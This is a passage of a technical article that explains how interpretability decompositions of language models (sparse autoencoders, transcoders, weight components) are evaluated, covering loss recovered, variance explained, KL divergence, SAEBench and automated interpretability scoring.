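# Shared evaluation metrics for interpretability decompositions

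## What is being compared, and why one score is not enough

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A language model consists of millions or billions of numbers learned in training, and researchers usually start by breaking it into parts they can examine one at a time. A method for doing this is called a decomposition, and the parts are called its components. There are now several competing kinds of decomposition, each with many variants. Researchers rank them with a few standard scores, such as how much of the model's performance the decomposition preserves or how well a short description fits each component, but different scores often give different rankings.

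### Activation vectors and loss

A language model takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Almost all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each position in the text has its own activation vector, a long list of numbers, which begins as an embedding of the token and its place. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, whose several "heads" bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, a small network with one hidden layer of neurons), which works on each position alone. Slightly simplified from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, one layer does this:

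$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The plus signs mean that each sublayer adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. So at any depth, the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one number per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to one.

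Next-token cross-entropy loss measures how good the probabilities are. For each position, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and take minus its natural logarithm. Then average over a large body of text:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

A model that assigned probability 1 to the right token every time would have a loss of 0. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Training a language model mostly means reducing this loss, and we also use it below to check whether a decomposition has damaged the model.

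### Neurons

The hidden layer of an MLP is already divided into neurons, so they can be used as components without further decomposition. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what they are for. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

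One likely cause is superposition, the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Korean. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, but the network's nonlinearities can filter most of it out as long as few features are present at once. Each neuron then helps represent many features.

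Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Their example has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7.

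The case against neurons is less settled than it looked in 2023. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned dictionaries meant to replace them.

### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known replacement is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a separate small network that researchers train on a frozen model's activation vectors, and its job is to rebuild each vector from a few entries of a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version as an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

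$$h_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + b_j) \quad \text{for each latent } j$$

$$\hat{x} = b_0 + \sum_j h_j\, d_j$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ is its reconstruction. Each entry of h is the activation of one latent, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a latent is either off or positive. The vector e_j is the encoder direction of latent j, d_j is its decoder direction, and b_j and b_0 are constants that the SAE also learns. The latent adds the fixed vector d_j, scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction. The first term of the loss penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes large activations, which pushes most latents to zero. λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

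The dictionary usually has far more entries than the vector has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", where the activation vector might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". An ideal SAE would have a latent for each of these features and keep the latents for absent features off.

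L0 is the usual measure of how sparse the result is. It is the number of non-zero entries of h, averaged over tokens:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\#\{j : h_j(x) \neq 0\}\,\big]$$

A lower L0 means a sparser code. L0 is a count, so it changes only in jumps and gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. The basic SAE instead penalises the sum of the activations (the L1 norm in the loss above). Newer designs such as TopK keep only the k largest activations and set the rest to zero, which fixes L0 by construction. Most work uses L0 values between about 20 and 200. Papers need to report L0 alongside any other score, because allowing more active latents makes reconstruction easier.

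### Transcoders

An SAE describes the model's state at one point, but not how the model computes the next state from it. If a latent before an MLP sublayer affects a latent after it, the effect passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and what a researcher finds by tracing that path on one input may not hold on another.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. It takes the MLP's input and tries to predict the MLP's output:

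$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

where z(x) holds the activations of the transcoder's features. A trained transcoder can then stand in for the MLP. The strength of the direct connection between an early feature and a later one becomes a product of two numbers: the early feature's activation on this input, and the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The second number is the same for every input, and it is the main reason that Dunefsky and colleagues give for preferring transcoders when tracing computations. When they looked through 50 random features of each kind, without knowing which were which, they found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's, so the change of target did not seem to cost anything in readability.

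Transcoders can be large, with 163,840 features per layer in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Cross-layer transcoders take one MLP's input and help predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. How much either kind improves on neurons is disputed, since Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, find that many transcoder features closely match single neurons.

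### Weight components

SAEs and transcoders are both approximations bolted on from outside. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the model's own weights. In the method of Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, each weight matrix becomes a sum of very simple matrices, each the outer product of two vectors:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

For an activation vector x, piece c computes the number V_c · x and outputs the vector U_c scaled by that number. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

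Infinitely many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the training has to pick out a useful one. Bushnaq and colleagues train for four things. The pieces must add up to the original weights. As few of them as possible should matter on any one input. The model's output must be preserved when any combination of the pieces that don't matter is removed, including combinations an adversarial search chooses to do as much damage as possible. And each piece should be as simple as possible. A piece therefore counts as "active" on an input when the model needs it there, whereas a latent counts as active when its value is non-zero.

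The approach is newer than the others, and researchers have tried it on fewer models. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) has since demonstrated a related method on Qwen-3-8B, a model about a hundred times larger. This method ties each weight component to the activation features it takes in or puts out.

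### Nobody has the answer key

There is no list of the features that a language model really uses. If there were, we could easily score a decomposition by matching its components to the list and counting the misses. It is not even certain that a correct list could exist. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether networks are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

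They also looked for a single number that would do for SAEs what test loss does for ordinary machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. They first tried the total information needed to describe the data using the dictionary. This did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and a run with hundreds of active latents per token could score better than a much sparser one. In the end they relied on inspecting latents by hand, checking how often latents fire, reconstruction error, and toy models with known features.

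The field has since settled on proxy metrics, which are computable scores that should rise as the decomposition improves. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that SAE designs improve by small steps (a new penalty, a new activation function), that researchers justify each step by its proxy scores, and that later work builds on whichever variant won. If the proxies don't track quality, the effort goes into the wrong variants.

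### Why the training loss cannot be the judge

For years, most papers on new SAE designs used the obvious proxy, which is what the SAE already minimises. They plotted reconstruction error against L0 and judged the design with the lower curve to be better.

Neither half of that loss is a useful measure on its own. Principal component analysis, a standard way of re-expressing data along its main axes of variation, reconstructs activation vectors perfectly if it keeps every axis, but then nearly all its components are active on every token. A dictionary that never activates is perfectly sparse. Requiring both good reconstruction and sparsity still allows useless solutions. Karvonen and colleagues give the counterexample of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. It has one latent for every activation vector that could ever occur, and each latent's decoder direction points along its vector. Exactly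 one latent is active per input and the reconstruction error is zero. No real dictionary could beat it on the plot, yet it explains nothing because it is a lookup table. "Canada" in one sentence and "Canada" in another would have two unrelated latents, with nothing to indicate that both involve a country.

The problem also occurs in finite dictionaries of ordinary size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with 50 known features, of which 11 are active on an average input, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 latents at a time. They compared it with an SAE built by hand from the 50 correct directions, under the same limit. The trained SAE had a lower mean squared error than the correct one, 2.73 versus 4.88, even though its latents were mixtures of several features.

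This happens because the features in the toy model are correlated. With 5 latents for 11 features, the correct dictionary leaves out 6 features. A latent that also includes a little of the features that tend to occur with its own recovers some of that loss on average. In a smaller version with five features, an SAE that started at the correct solution moved away from it during training when its L0 was set to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2. Below the true L0, the correct dictionary is provably not even a local minimum of the expected error.

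How far this applies to real models depends on whether they have anything like a true L0, which depends on their features being separate directions that add up. If they do, researchers relying on the standard plot would throw away a perfect dictionary. Reconstruction still matters, since a dictionary that loses most of the activation vector cannot explain much of what the model does. Karvonen and colleagues treat a good reconstruction score as "necessary but not sufficient", which seems right.

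### SAEBench

Their answer was to measure many things at once. SAEBench is a battery of eight metrics for SAEs, and Chanin calls it the de facto standard. The metrics fall into four groups:

- **Concept detection.** Sparse probing tests whether a labelled concept can be read from a few latents. Feature absorption looks for latents with arbitrary holes in them, such as a "starts with S" latent that stays off for some S-words because more specific latents have taken those over.
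- **Interpretability.** One language model describes a latent in words, and a judge model then uses the description to predict which passages activate it.
- **Reconstruction.** Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activation vector.
- **Disentanglement.** Four tests check whether an intervention on a few latents affects one concept and spares the others. RAVEL tries, for instance, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still knowing that Parisians speak French. Unlearning tries to remove dangerous biology knowledge and nothing else. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) set chosen latents to zero and watch what happens to simple classifiers.

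SAE Bench's design follows five requirements. The metrics should be diverse, because any single metric can hide a trade-off. The framework should be extensible, so that others can add tests. A full run should take no more than one or two hours per SAE, a single script should run everything, and the results should be reproducible. The current software roughly keeps to the time limit, taking about 115 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents on a single consumer graphics card, plus 177 minutes of one-off setup. RAVEL is the slowest part of both. The software also includes a newer version of sparse probing that, according to Chanin, uses 113 datasets, compared with 5 in the original.

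Karvonen and colleagues also trained over 200 SAEs to try the battery on, covering seven architectures, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. They trained each SAE on a middle layer of one of two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M. They used the same 500 million tokens in the same order for every SAE, so a difference in score should come from the SAE's design and not from its training data. Many of the metrics change with L0, so the researchers advise testing any new design at several sparsities alongside a comparable baseline.

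The eight results are not combined into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary. The metrics differ in scale and noise, and someone who wants to remove a concept from a model has different priorities from someone who wants to read its latents. A single score would also hide disagreements between the metrics. For example, the Matryoshka SAE leads on several disentanglement metrics but trails on reconstruction.

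SAEBench has gaps. Six of its eight metrics, all except automated interpretability and loss recovered, depend on labelled concepts, so they cover only a small fraction of any dictionary's latents. The software requires an object that can encode and decode an activation vector, which suits an SAE much better than a piece of a weight matrix. None of the metrics measures how well freely written text follows a steered concept. *AxBench* (2025), a separate benchmark, measures this with a language model as judge. The SAEBench metrics also do not directly test whether a latent is a basic unit or a bundle of smaller ones. One way to test this is to train a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the first and see whether they decompose into smaller units.

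Taken together, these tests cover six properties that one might want from a decomposition of any kind.

| Property | Question | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the model behave as before when the decomposition stands in for the original computation? | Loss recovered |
| Describability | Does a short description of a component predict where it is active? | Automated interpretability score |
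| Concept detection | Can a known concept be read from a few components? | k-sparse probing |
| Steerability | Does changing a component change the intended behaviour and leave the rest alone? | Judged steering (AxBench), RAVEL, unlearning |
| Atomicity | Can a component be divided into simpler meaningful ones? | Meta-SAE |
| Completeness | Is anything that the model uses missing from the decomposition, or from the components said to carry a concept? | Ablation of the chosen components (SCR, TPP), feature absorption |

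## Loss recovered: does the model still work on the reconstruction?

The most direct test of a decomposition is to run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original vector. If the model behaves as before, the decomposition is faithful. Loss recovered scores this on a scale where 1 means the loss doesn't increase and 0 means it increases as much as it does when the vector is deleted.

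### Closeness is not faithfulness

It is easier to measure how near the reconstruction lies to the original vector, and most papers report that too. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the two. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides this error by how much the vectors vary around their own average, x̄:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

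A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and guessing the average vector every time gives 1. "Variance explained" is one minus the FVU.

These measures are purely geometric, so an error of a given length counts the same whichever way it points. But the model's later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, so two reconstructions at the same distance from the original can damage the model's predictions by very different amounts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports an example in GPT-2 small. At 128 active latents and equal squared error, SAEs with the TopK rule damaged predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions.

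Researchers have also compared SAE errors with random errors of the same length. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes how the SAE errors looked worse at first, but the gap disappeared in follow-up work that used a different comparison direction. It is therefore unclear whether SAE errors are unusually harmful, though the direction of an error clearly matters.

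Closeness and faithfulness can even rank two decompositions in opposite orders. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of an MLP on each token and corrected the result with a trained linear map. On Gemma 3 4B, this replacement changed the model's output probabilities less than transcoders did, yet it left much more variance unexplained. Extra correction terms improved the variance figure without making the model behave any more like the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behavior. (The neurons did have some help here. The linear map trained partly on the model's output, whereas the usual transcoder loss covers only squared error.)

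Variance explained has a further problem in models with massive activations, which are huge values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so their variance explained is close to 100% however badly they do on everything else. If the direction holds a share w₁ of the variance, then

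$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the reported FVU understates the error on the rest by a factor of about 890. The table below shows five of the models that Delisle and Tan tested, each with an SAE of 64 active latents. The last column shows how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original vector, in nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms).

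| Model | Variance explained | Same, outside the first principal component | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 85.9% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.7% | 71.6% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.080 |

Measuring how a reconstruction affects a model requires running the model, because variance explained does not reliably predict the loss increase. Gemma-2-9B has by far the lowest variance explained but also the smallest loss increase. Leaving the dominant direction out of the variance calculation only partly fixes this mismatch. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B remain close on the corrected figure, but their loss increases differ by a factor of 2.7.

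### Three runs through the model

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

1. Run the untouched model on held-out text and record its average next-token loss. Call this H_orig.
2. Run it again on the same text, with the activation vector at the SAE's layer set to zero at every position. Call the loss H₀.
3. Run it a third time, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the vector. Call the loss H*.

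The score is the share of the gap between the ablated and the intact model that the reconstruction closes:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} = 1 - \frac{H^* - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 nats, the zero-ablated model 11.0, and the model running on the reconstruction 3.4. The score is then (3.4 − 11.0) / (3.0 − 11.0) = 0.95. The second form of the formula gives the same result, because the reconstruction adds 0.4 nats of loss and zero-ablation adds 8.0, and 1 − 0.4 / 8.0 = 0.95.

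The text samples are small. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues use 3,200 sequences of the same length. Karvonen and colleagues also skip the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, because some SAEs are not trained on them. Skipping these tokens can change what the test measures. In Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations occur mainly at the first position, and Delisle and Tan found that dropping that position cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7%.

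### The choice of ablation baseline

The denominator is 8 nats because the baseline is zero ablation. In the residual stream, zeroing the vector deletes the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added to it, so the later layers receive an input unlike any in training. Mean ablation is milder because it substitutes the average activation vector, which keeps whatever is constant across inputs and removes only what depends on the text.

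If mean ablation gives a loss of 7.0 in the example above, the same reconstruction scores (3.4 − 7.0) / (3.0 − 7.0) = 0.90, even though the SAE, the model and the 0.4-nat increase in loss are unchanged.

A good argument for the stricter baseline, mean ablation, is that zero ablation gives credit to a reconstruction that carries no information about the text. A "dictionary" with no latents that outputs the average vector for every token has, by definition, the mean-ablation loss of 7.0. It scores 0.5 against zero ablation but correctly scores 0 against mean ablation.

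*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) is unusual in reporting loss recovered against both zero ablation and mean ablation. Its smallest GPT-2 dictionary, with 768 latents, scores 0.915 against zero ablation and 0.876 against mean ablation. Mean ablation therefore raises this model's loss about two-thirds as much as zero ablation does, so replacing every activation with the mean would score about 0.3 on the zero-ablation scale. One score can't be converted into the other at a fixed rate, since a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 16,384 latents scores almost the same on both, with 0.983 against zero ablation and 0.980 against mean ablation.

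The score also depends on where the ablation is applied. Zeroing the output of one MLP removes a single term from the residual stream's sum, and the model often still performs fairly well without it. The denominator is then much smaller, so 0.4 nats of damage would lower the score far more. A percentage for an MLP output is therefore not comparable to one for the residual stream, even in the same model.

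### High percentages can hide large damage

Most published scores lie above 0.9, where a small difference in score can mean a large difference in the remaining damage. The smallest GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained scores 0.915 against zero ablation, and the largest, with 98,304 latents, scores 0.980. This reduces the remaining damage by more than three-quarters, from 0.085 to 0.020.

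In the best-known example, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. They also found that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted had the same loss as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because of how loss falls during training. The first several nats of improvement take little compute, as the model learns which words are common and which tend to follow each other. The last few tenths of a nat take most of the compute and probably reflect most of what makes a strong model interesting. Zero ablation sets the bottom of the scale at a loss that even a very weak model would beat, so nearly all of the scale covers things a weak model can do.

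**Compute-equivalent loss** is the alternative that Gao and colleagues prefer. Bushnaq and colleagues use a version of it for their weight components, finding the point in the model's own training when it had the same loss as the decomposed model. Their small language model has a loss of 2.71 nats. With all the weight components switched on, the loss is 2.72, which corresponds to 82% of the pretraining compute, so an increase of 0.01 nats is equivalent to an 18% reduction in compute. With random partial removal of the components that the input does not need, the loss is 2.84, or 27% of the compute. With only the components rated above 0.5 for importance switched on, it is 3.02, or 8%.

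This scale shows much more clearly how serious the damage is, but it requires a training curve or a family of smaller models, which outside researchers often lack. It also depends on how efficiently the developers trained the original model, as Bushnaq and colleagues note when they compare their 8–27% for a whole model with the 10% for one layer of GPT-4. And a damaged strong model may differ from a weak model with the same loss, since it may have kept rare knowledge and lost something basic.

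**The raw loss increase**, H* − H_orig, is easy to calculate and needs no baseline, so a very damaging ablation can't make the reconstruction look better. In the worked example it is 0.4 nats, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls by a third. But it is hard to compare across models, because a tenth of a nat represents more learning in a strong model than in a weak one.

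**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the replacement. If p is the original distribution and q is the new one, then

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Loss looks only at the token that really came next, so it can miss large changes. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with probability 0.4 for Canberra, 0.5 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne. The reconstruction leaves Canberra at 0.4 but swaps the other two. The loss on this token is 0.92 nats both times, as if nothing had happened, while the KL divergence is 0.64.

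This makes KL the better measure of faithfulness, since the aim is to preserve the model's behavior, including its mistakes. Some of the differences KL picks up may be noise that nobody needs to explain, whereas a rise in the loss shows that the reconstruction has dropped something useful for prediction. Gao and colleagues report both, which takes little extra compute because both can be calculated from the same runs.

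### The sparsity-fidelity curve

L0 has a large effect on all of these scores. Delisle and Tan trained otherwise identical SAEs on GPT-2 with 32, 64 and 128 active latents. These left 18%, 15% and 11% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, respectively. Doubling the dictionary size with 64 active latents reduced the unexplained share only from 15% to 13%.

This is why researchers compare whole curves of loss recovered (or squared error) against L0 rather than single scores. Which design does best often depends on the L0. In the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, the designs differ clearly at an L0 below 100, where BatchTopK (a variant of TopK that sets the number of active latents per batch instead of per token) does best and the basic ReLU design does worst. Between 100 and 500, most of them perform about equally well. A comparison at a single L0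 could therefore suggest either that BatchTopK is better or that the choice of design hardly matters.

Matching L0 is easy for TopK designs but awkward for designs that use a sparsity penalty, because their L0 is known only after training. The JumpReLU SAE is one such design, and Leask and colleagues criticize its original evaluation for picking the nearest available SAEs and so comparing ones with significantly different sparsity. Gao and colleagues instead interpolated between the data points they had.

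Some designs carry information outside the latents, which should be counted along with them. Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction from the activation vector before the SAE sees it, then adding it back exactly afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the loss increase from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. Because the method passes one extra number per token, they also retrained with 63 latents plus that number. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 99% of the improvement in reconstruction, and three other models kept between 68% and 80%.

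Gao and colleagues argue that comparing squared error across dictionary sizes is unfair, because a larger dictionary offers more choices for the same number of active latents. A fair plot therefore also holds dictionary size fixed. For decompositions of different kinds, it isn't obvious what L0 should count.

### Other texts and more layers

A loss recovered score applies to one kind of text and, usually, one layer. Both limits matter in practice.

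In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for the same models. At every L0, the medical SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance, and they also recovered more loss, probably because a general dictionary uses its limited latents for patterns that are common everywhere. Anyone studying how a model answers medical questions should therefore measure the loss on medical questions, because a good average over web text is weak evidence about them. A feature that the model needs once in a million tokens also barely affects an average. Another option is to run standard language benchmarks with the SAE in place. Engels and colleagues list this among earlier evaluations, but SAEBench does not include it.

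The restriction to one layer is more serious. Following a computation through the network requires replacing many layers, and each replacement receives the imperfect output of the ones before it. Errors can build up, so good scores for single layers do not guarantee that the replacements will work together.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by replacing all four MLP layers of their model at once, with either their weight components or transcoders. Counts of active components are not directly comparable between the two methods, because a weight component belongs to only one of an MLP's two matrices, while one feature of a cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers. They therefore measured sparsity in three ways, as active components per module, active components per MLP output and total active parameters. On all three measures, the weight components raised the loss less than the transcoders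 at a given sparsity.

They acknowledge that this comparison was not quite fair, because their method trains on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders train to match each layer separately. When they trained and tested everything on a range of objectives, the weight components no longer did better on all of them. The weight components were still more robust, since the transcoders did well on their training objective but worse on others, and the weight components did not show this overfitting.

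### Training for the score

If the goal is to preserve the model's output, one could train the SAE for exactly that. In an end-to-end SAE, the later layers run on the reconstruction during training, and the loss is the KL divergence between the resulting output ŷ and the original output y. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes it as

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y)$$

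End-to-end SAEs are trained on KL divergence instead of squared error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that at the same L0 they cause a smaller increase in loss and use fewer latents for a high-variance direction that hardly affects the output. But SAEs trained on KL alone vary between random initializations, and the model reaches the right output through different computations in the later layers, from an internal state that it would not normally be in. An optional second term, which penalizes differences in the later layers' activations, is meant to prevent this.

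Full end-to-end training also takes a lot of compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) finds that it is enough to train on KL and squared error together for only the last 25 million tokens, which removes 20–50% of the loss increase. Other quick fixes, including a linear correction, do about as well, and combining them doesn't help further. This suggests that they all correct the same easily fixed error, which fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that one linear map greatly improved the pruned neurons.

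So a sizable part of the loss gap between two SAEs may have little to do with how well their latents match the model's features. The same paper ran the fine-tuned SAEs on SAEBench's concept-based tests, and some scores went up while others went down. Loss recovered is also no longer an independent check once an SAE has trained on the model's output. It shows that the training worked, much as low squared error does for an ordinary SAE. The same is true of weight components, even though part of their training is adversarial.

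### One score for the whole sum

The model receives only the sum of the latents' contributions, so any other set of latents with the same sum gets the same score. Take the vector for "Canada" again, with one latent supplying "country" and another supplying "starts with C". A second dictionary has a single latent for "country that starts with C", pointing along the sum of those two directions. The second dictionary has a lower L0, but both give the same reconstruction and the same loss, so we can't use loss recovered to determine which one has the right parts.

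A high loss recovered score does not show that the parts of a decomposition reflect something the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, SAEs often got similar reconstruction metrics whether they were trained on a transformer with random weights or on a trained one.

An experiment by Delisle and Tan shows that an SAE's latents can change a lot while its reconstruction stays nearly the same. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from five random starts and identified the 50 latents in each whose removal raised the loss the most. Only 6% of these had a close match in another run. Adding a small penalty on the size of the activations raised this to 95%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction each changed by less than 1%.

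The same experiment shows a problem with extending the metric to single latents by zeroing them one at a time and recording the loss. In five of the models, the 50 latents that mattered most by this measure matched across training runs far less often than latents in general, though one would expect the latents most important to the model to turn up in every run. The cause is again the dominant direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild it from several latents that each point partly along it and partly elsewhere, with the other parts canceling out. Removing one of these latents leaves the other parts without full cancellation, which harms the model even if the latent corresponds to nothing the model uses. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of a latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction, this caused 88–100% of the damage that removing the whole latent did.

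Existing SAEs do not need retraining to avoid this. Leaving out the latents that point noticeably along the dominant direction, at most 4% of those in use, raised the match rate for the top 50 to between 78% and 96%.

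## Automated interpretability: can a component be described in words?

Loss recovered is measured on the sum of all the components, so a dictionary can score well even if its individual components make no sense. The automated interpretability score is computed for one component at a time. It measures how well a judge, usually a language model, can use a short written description, such as "names of countries", to predict where the component is active.

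### From simulation to yes-or-no questions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They showed GPT-4 a list of tokens with the neuron's activation on each and asked for a description. In a separate step, GPT-4 saw only the description and some new text, and had to simulate the neuron by predicting its activation on every token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predicted ones â, taken over all tokens t:

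$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the neuron's activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation to them. OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also found that GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too broad, a problem that has persisted in later work.

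Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge makes a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that this effort is mostly wasted for SAE latents. A latent is zero on nearly all tokens, so whether it is active matters more than its exact value. They therefore treat a description as a classifier that should separate activating passages from the rest, and they propose two tests that need less compute. In **detection**, the judge reads a whole passage and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In **fuzzing**, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether these are the ones that activate the latent.

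Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. A description that names the right token but omits its context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the token is common. A description can also pass detection despite naming the wrong token if it gets the context right.

Paulo and colleagues compared their tests with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The costs below are for 100 passages per latent, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge for the first three tests.

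| Test | How it works | Cost per 100,000 latents | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Judge says whether a passage activates the latent | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Judge says whether the right tokens carry marks | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Judge predicts the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | A small model measures how similar description and passage are | $50 | 0.32 |

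Detection and fuzzing scores agree with human judgments about as well as simulation scores do, and they cost much less to compute. Most later work uses one or both methods.

### The pipeline step by step

1. **Collect activations.** Run the model on a large body of text and record where each component is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. That is not enough for rare latents: in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 latents, 15% never fired on this text.
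2. **Write a description.** Sample some activating passages, highlight the active tokens and ask an "explainer" model what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens each.
3. **Build a test set.** Combine other activating passages with control passages on which the component is silent. When comparing ways to write descriptions, Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each per latent and took ten activating passages from each tenth (decile) of the range of activation strengths.
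4. **Ask the judge.** Give it the description and the unlabeled passages, and have it predict which ones activate the component.
5. **Compute accuracy** by comparing the predictions with the recorded activations.

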